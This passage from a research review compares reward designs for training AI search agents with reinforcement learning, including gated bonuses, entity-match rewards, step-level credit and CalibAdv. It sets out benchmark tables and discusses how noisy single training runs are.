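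Gating thus helps most with questions the agent can already answer fairly often. *What Broke &amp; Why* describes a search agent trained on correctness alone that stalled around step 2,000, below the score of a smaller published agent. It attributes this partly to groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. A gated bonus would restore a training signal only in the all-right groups. *QuarkMedSearch* avoids much of the problem by filtering out questions before training if they are too hard or too easy.

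A gate also requires an answer that can be marked right or wrong, and a research report can't be marked that way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives half of its reward for meeting a report's rubric and the other half for format, citations and use of search, with no gate. A report that meets none of the rubric could in principle score 0.5, the same as one that meets all of it but fails on everything else. A trainer could require a minimum rubric score before giving the rest of the reward, but would have to choose that minimum.

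### Keeping a signal without paying for wrong answers

One compromise is to give partly correct answers part of the reward for intermediate steps. *LexiHorizon* (2026) has a judge grade answers in steps of a quarter, and multiplies a bonus for searching by that grade. This helps with questions that have several parts, but a near-miss on a single name, such as answering Payer when the correct answer is Weyprecht, would probably still get 0.

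Ranking rewards in tiers doesn't solve the problem either. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards every correct answer in a valid format more than any wrong one, and every wrong answer in a valid format more than invalid output. All valid wrong answers earn the same reward, so a group of only these answers still gives no signal.

Changing the reward over time looks more promising. Chen and colleagues trained one agent with their gated reward on 400 questions and another with outcome rewards on the same questions, then gave both the same outcome-only training on 600 more. The first agent rose from 36.6% to 42.8%, and the second only from 32.6% to 33.5%. Early process rewards may have lasting benefits, although each schedule was run only once. But the agent already answered about 31% of test questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so it probably had enough successes for a gated reward to rank.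 A weak search agent would instead need credit for near-misses first and a gate later. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this when they phased out E-GRPO's bonus, which made little difference, but they didn't add a gated bonus afterward.

Another approach is to help the agent answer correctly early in training, so that some intermediate steps can be rewarded despite the gate. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't specific to search, adds worked examples to some training prompts. The probability of including them typically starts between 0.5 and 1 and falls steadily to 0 by the end of training. InfoFlow's hints serve a similar purpose in search, but InfoFlow combined them with an ungated bonus, so its results don't show how well hints would work with a gate.

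Switching by difficulty would reward intermediate progress only where the answers give no signal. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this when they limited credit for retrieved evidence to groups with tied answer scores. This kept only about a quarter of the gain in evidence coverage from using the credit everywhere, and almost none of the gain in answer match, with an F1 of 51.3% against 51.25% for outcome rewards. Tied groups may matter more on harder questions, though.

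Their credit may not need a gate as much, because it applies only to search queries and doesn't reinforce the wrong answer that follows. *IG-Search* (2026) gives informative queries positive credit even when every answer in the group is wrong. By contrast, *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) adds an ungated process score to the reward for the whole rollout, so good earlier decisions can raise the reward for a wrong answer.

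A trainer could combine these ideas by using a gated bonus in groups with a correct answer and query-only credit in all-wrong groups. It would have to apply the weight on the query-only credit after standardization, or GRPO would cancel the weight. A weight of 0.3 would shrink the earlier advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90 to 0.45, 0.09, −0.27 and −0.27. None of these experiments tests this combination. It would also be worth comparing it with query-only credit in every group, which was Huang and colleagues' best version and needs no gate.

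## Partial credit compared with outcome-only training

Most of the evidence for partial credit comes from the people who designed the rewards. They have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline, so a test by another group is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in January 2026 on E-GRPO, which rewards mentioning listed entities. They compared it with plain GRPO and with their own C-GRPO, which rewards supported clues only when the answer is correct.

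### Three rewards on the same data

Zhang and colleagues trained all three agents on the same questions, from the same starting models. Their comparison of C-GRPO with the other two is the most open to bias. They had less at stake in whether GRPO or E-GRPO came second, although they argue that rewarding wrong answers misleads training.

Each agent was tested with a context limit of 64,000 tokens, as in training, and again with 128,000. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent at 64,000 tokens, then at 128,000.

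| Model and training | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitation only | 34.0 / 44.3 | 39.5 / 46.0 | 7.7 / 14.1 | 10.1 / 16.6 | 22.8 / 30.3 |
| 4B, GRPO | 41.0 / 41.3 | 40.5 / 41.1 | 12.9 / 14.7 | 16.6 / 17.5 | 27.8 / 28.7 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 43.7 / 45.0 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 11.5 / 14.5 | 16.5 / 20.2 | 28.5 / 30.5 |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 50.3 / 54.0 | 48.9 / 50.2 | 13.9 / 17.5 | 18.2 / 24.7 | 32.8 / 36.6 |
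| 30B, imitation only | 43.0 / 54.3 | 46.0 / 50.8 | 12.2 / 20.5 | 15.8 / 24.7 | 29.3 / 37.6 |
| 30B, GRPO | 51.3 / 52.0 | 51.1 / 51.1 | 16.0 / 18.9 | 24.1 / 26.1 | 35.6 / 37.0 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 51.7 / 55.7 | 52.8 / 55.3 | 13.1 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 24.0 | 33.7 / 38.4 |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 55.3 / 57.7 | 53.7 / 56.3 | 17.9 / 24.8 | 26.0 / 33.3 | 38.2 / 43.0 |

With a 30-billion-parameter model and the shorter limit, E-GRPO scores 2.9 points below GRPO on BrowseComp and 7.0 below on BrowseComp-ZH. The first deficit is about two standard errors, and the second is at least that many. E-GRPO is slightly ahead on the other two tests, but the evidence for these gains is weaker than for the losses, and the xbench-DeepSearch difference is only about one attempt in 300.

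In the table's other three combinations of model and context limit, E-GRPO's average is higher than GRPO's by about one to two points. The extra context raises the 30B agent's average by 4.7 points with E-GRPO but by only 1.4 with GRPO. Apparently, the GRPO agent had learned to finish within 64,000 tokens, while the E-GRPO agent was still running out of context on some questions. On BrowseComp, however, E-GRPO scores lower than GRPO in all four combinations.

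Outcome rewards also do poorly under the longer limit. Both GRPO agents score lower on average than the imitation-only models they started from, and E-GRPO scores barely higher than those models. Of the three methods, only C-GRPO clearly keeps its gains.

The 30B agent trained with E-GRPO also did poorly at writing research reports, scoring 36.1 out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench. That was below GRPO (39.3) and the imitation-only model (37.5), while C-GRPO scored 42.0. At 4B, E-GRPO scored 36.6, ahead of GRPO's 34.8. Either entity rewards suit the larger model less well, or that one 30B training run went badly. A second 30B run would help distinguish these explanations.

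### Why E-GRPO's advantage might not carry over

Zhao and colleagues originally found that E-GRPO outperformed GRPO on all four of these benchmarks, at both model sizes. Their setup differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

- **Models.** Zhao and colleagues' 30B agent started from an "Instruct" version of Qwen3, and Zhang and colleagues' from the "Thinking" version, which is built to reason at length. Longer reasoning contains more names, so it can match more listed entities by chance.
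- **Length of training.** The original runs had about 80 updates, each on 64 questions. Zhang and colleagues used 2,234 questions three times, with 16 per update, which works out at about 420 updates. This gives an agent more opportunity to learn to exploit the entity bonus, if it is exploitable.
- **Context.** The original training limit was 32,000 tokens, half of Zhang and colleagues'.
- **Entity lists.** Zhao and colleagues kept the lists while generating their questions. Zhang and colleagues used DeepDive, an existing dataset, and their description of the training doesn't explain how they obtained its entity lists or chose E-GRPO's weight.

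I think the entity lists are the most important of these to check. A poor list would hurt E-GRPO but not the other two methods, since C-GRPO's clues come from the question itself.

Results from other groups are mixed. In the *STAMP* experiments, E-GRPO also scored below GRPO on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch, again with a 30B model and again in a paper proposing a competing method. In the FactAgent experiments, which used easier question sets and a 7B model, E-GRPO scored 2.6 points higher than Search-R1, which trains only on outcomes. The outside evidence therefore gives E-GRPO some support on ordinary questions, but is mostly unfavorable on the hard browsing questions it was designed for.

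### Rewards for retrieving the answer

The best-known negative result is older and concerns a different score. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added 0.1 to the reward for a wrong answer if the agent had retrieved a passage containing the correct answer. They trained two model sizes with two algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and averaged exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering datasets.

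| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward (%) | With retrieval reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The reward lowered accuracy in three of the four pairs, and raising its weight made the 7B PPO agent worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already trains the agent to search well, because retrieving the right information makes a correct answer more likely. They add that checking for the answer's exact wording may push the agent away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

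This is weak evidence against entity lists or sub-goals, because the reward gives no credit for intermediate facts. On the *Revenant* question, an agent that finds DiCaprio and *Titanic* but no page naming Cameron gets no bonus. An agent that retrieves Cameron's name but answers with the producer gets the bonus, even though it misread what it found.

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues offered the more general explanation that the benefit of a retrieval reward depends on what receives the credit. In their experiments, rewarding evidence coverage helped more when individual queries received the credit than when the whole rollout received a bonus.

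Placement can't be the whole explanation, however. Huang and colleagues also tested a score for retrieving the answer that was much like Jin and colleagues' and, like theirs, was applied to the whole rollout. This bonus raised exact-match accuracy by about two points, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found.

One difference is that Jin and colleagues gave the bonus only to wrong answers, while Huang and colleagues gave it to right and wrong answers alike. Jin and colleagues' 7B agents already earned 0.4 for a wrong answer in the right format, so an agent that had retrieved the correct answer would earn 0.5 for answering wrongly and 1 for answering correctly. In Huang and colleagues' setup, a correct answer still earned a full point more than a wrong one. They also trained on questions with up to four steps, used F1 as the outcome reward and started from an instruction-tuned model. Any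 of these differences, or ordinary variation between runs, could explain the disagreement.

### How large the gains are

The table below lists the gains that each method's designers reported over the closest version without the intermediate reward. "Hard search tests" refers to the four tests in the comparison above.

| Intermediate reward | Model size | Task | Gain (points) | Repeated training runs |
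|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matches, E-GRPO (Zhao and colleagues) | 7B; 30B | Hard search tests | 2.2; 0.9 | No |
| Waypoints in self-play | 8B | Seven question-answering sets | 0.9 | Yes |
| Weighted sub-goals (*InfoFlow*) | 7B | BrowseComp-Plus | 1.8 | No |
| Coverage credited to queries (Huang and colleagues) | 4B | Seven question-answering sets, F1 | 3.1 | No |
| Estimated value of saved facts, FactAgent | 7B | Seven question-answering sets | 10.7 | No |
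| Clues behind correct answers, C-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 4B; 30B | Hard search tests, 64,000 tokens | 5.1; 2.6 | No |
| Retrieved answer (Jin and colleagues) | 7B, PPO; GRPO | Seven question-answering sets | −1.5; −1.0 | No |
| Progress credited to each turn, *ProCredit* | 4B; 9B; 35B | Operating apps | 5.2; 5.4; 3.7 | Yes |

Most of the gains are between one and five points. FactAgent's gain is larger, partly because its baseline loses any information it doesn't save. Graph-distance credit is a much bigger outlier. It nearly tripled a 30B model's BrowseComp score, and that gain is unexplained.

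Only two rows include repeated training runs, and the noise differs greatly between them. The self-play scores barely varied between runs, so a gain of 0.9 is meaningful there. In *ProCredit*, the standard deviations at 9B were 1.0 for outcome rewards and 2.6 for per-turn credit. If you trained each version only once, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which is enough to hide most of the gains in the table or produce gains of that size by chance.

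Other choices in the setup can matter more than the reward. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing methods by training agents on the same 9,000 questions. The standard 2018 Wikipedia collection lacked evidence for 3,321 of those questions. Adding the missing documents before training raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which was more than the differences between the methods. It also moved the outcome-only method from third place to first.

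The format of the tool calls also affected scores. An 8B agent trained only on outcomes scored 49.5% with the format its base model already knew and 42.4% with another common one. If a paper takes its baseline score from earlier work that used a different format, the effect of the format could easily exceed that of a new reward.

The choice of checkpoint is another problem. In most of Zhao, Ding and colleagues' longer runs, accuracy peaked in the first half of training and then fell. Comparing two agents at the end of training may therefore show which one deteriorated less. Picking each agent's best checkpoint on the test questions would inflate both scores. Huang and colleagues used final checkpoints, but they had already used their test sets to guide development.

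Model judges add a smaller uncertainty. Aji and colleagues found that changing the judge moved scores by up to 0.8 points, about as much as E-GRPO's average gain at 30B. Judging errors that affect both agents equally cancel out, but a reward can change how an agent writes its answers. In Zhao and colleagues' polar example, the E-GRPO agent's final answer included the ship, the scientific initiative and the medal along with Weyprecht's name. A judge might be more likely to accept such an answer than a bare name, though we can't tell from one example whether this affected the scores.

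### Process credit without a target list

Zhao, Ding and colleagues also make the broadest comparison of outcome rewards with credit for individual steps. They test three step-level methods, none of which needs a list of entities or sub-goals. GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from similar situations. Tree-GRPO branches a rollout partway through and compares the branches. IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability the model gives the correct answer.

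They tested five combinations of model and tool-call format, scoring average exact match on five question-answering sets.

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
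| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Outcome-only training came first in three combinations, although its lead over IGPO in the first row is too small to matter. IGPO's collapse to 29.7% on the base model is more informative. Zhao, Ding and colleagues think a weaker model's own probabilities are too noisy to measure progress, which makes the intermediate reward misleading.

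Better searches also didn't guarantee better answers. Compared with the untrained model continuing from the same points, GiGPO raised the share of supporting documents found per search from 40.0% to 49.6%. Outcome-only training lowered this share from 41.7% to 37.2%, but taught the agent to retrieve fewer documents it had already seen. The outcome-only agent still answered more questions correctly in that setup. GiGPO also made its agent search less, which may have canceled the benefit of its better queries.

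### Repairing outcome-only training

Outcome rewards have a practical advantage that accuracy tables don't show. They require only questions and answers, so a trainer can use ordinary questions, and there is no entity list to get wrong or intermediate score to exploit. The agent can still guess. Among the 3,321 questions with missing evidence, the outcome-only agent answered 1,697 correctly at least once. For 866 of those, some rollouts were correct and others were not, so training reinforced answers that probably came from memory or luck. Adding the missing documents makes it possible to find these answers by searching, without changing the reward.

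The remaining problem is that outcome rewards penalize good steps in failed rollouts. Wu, Xie and colleagues, who had measured how often this happens, addressed it in April 2026 with a method called CalibAdv. If a share $c$ of the documents a step retrieves also appears in correct rollouts for the same question, CalibAdv changes a negative advantage $A$ to

$$A' = (1-c)\,A$$

Suppose the near-miss on the *Revenant* question has an advantage of −0.58, and one of its searches returns three documents, two of which a correct rollout also found. CalibAdv shrinks the penalty for that step to −0.19. If all three documents match, it removes the penalty but never gives the step a positive advantage. It doesn't reduce the penalty for repeated queries, since an agent could otherwise avoid penalties by searching for the same thing again.

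Wu, Xie and colleagues also found that GRPO training often collapsed into garbled text, which they linked to negative advantages outweighing positive ones. CalibAdv therefore strengthens the positive advantages on the final answer until they balance the negative ones. With a 7B model, it raised average F1 from 49.2% under GRPO to 56.7%. Much of that gain may come from stability, because GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205, and LLD, a method aimed only at preventing collapse, reached 54.7%. The four methods with step-level training signals in the same comparison scored between 47.8% and 52.5%. More stable training might therefore remove some of the apparent need for partial credit.

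CalibAdv can't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the group has no correct rollouts to compare with and its advantages are already zero. Imitation before reinforcement learning can make such groups less common. In *InfoFlow*, fine-tuning a pair of small agents on about 3,450 successful rollouts raised their accuracy from 17.2% to 34.3%. The share of questions they failed in all four attempts fell from 76.7% to 46.0%, which still leaves nearly half the questions with no signal from outcome rewards.

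Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO), which Wu, Kuang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, resembles partial credit. For each question, a stronger model collects about five short pieces of evidence from the web. After a failed rollout, the model under training recomputes the probability of each of its steps, given this evidence and its wrong answer. SSPO reduces the penalty for steps that become more probable and increases it, up to a cap, for steps that become less probable.

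The comparison uses the probability of the whole step, so small differences between tokens compound. If the evidence makes each of 100 tokens 1% more probable, the whole step becomes $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times as probable, and its penalty falls to 37% of the original. The final answer still determines whether training encourages or discourages the rollout.

With an 8B model, SSPO averaged 46.0% on BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES, a set of multi-step factual questions, against 43.6% for GRPO. It also beat GRPO trained for twice as many steps, so faster learning doesn't fully explain the gain. But the gain depended on the collected evidence. On a subset of BrowseComp, SSPO scored 14.5% with the evidence and 12.4% without it, while GRPO scored 12.8%. A trainer using SSPO would therefore still have to build something very similar to target lists.

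Simply training the model to copy the probabilities it produced when shown the evidence worked badly. With the evidence, the model needed only 3.5 steps per question instead of 17.7, and the version trained this way learned to search less. Its accuracy on the BrowseComp subset was 11.8%.

### What strong search agents use

Published descriptions of strong open agents mostly report outcome rewards. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that systems such as WebSailor-V2, WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch typically used only outcome rewards, which they attributed to efficiency and ease of scaling. Some more recent reports differ slightly. *QuarkMedSearch*, for example, adds a small formatting bonus for correct answers.

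Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained with outcome rewards, has about 30 billion parameters and scored 43.4% on BrowseComp with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 24.8% for Zhang and colleagues' C-GRPO agent of the same size. Tongyi's developers had proprietary training data, so the gap doesn't show that outcome rewards are better, but it suggests that a developer with limited time might gain more from better training data than from a more detailed reward.
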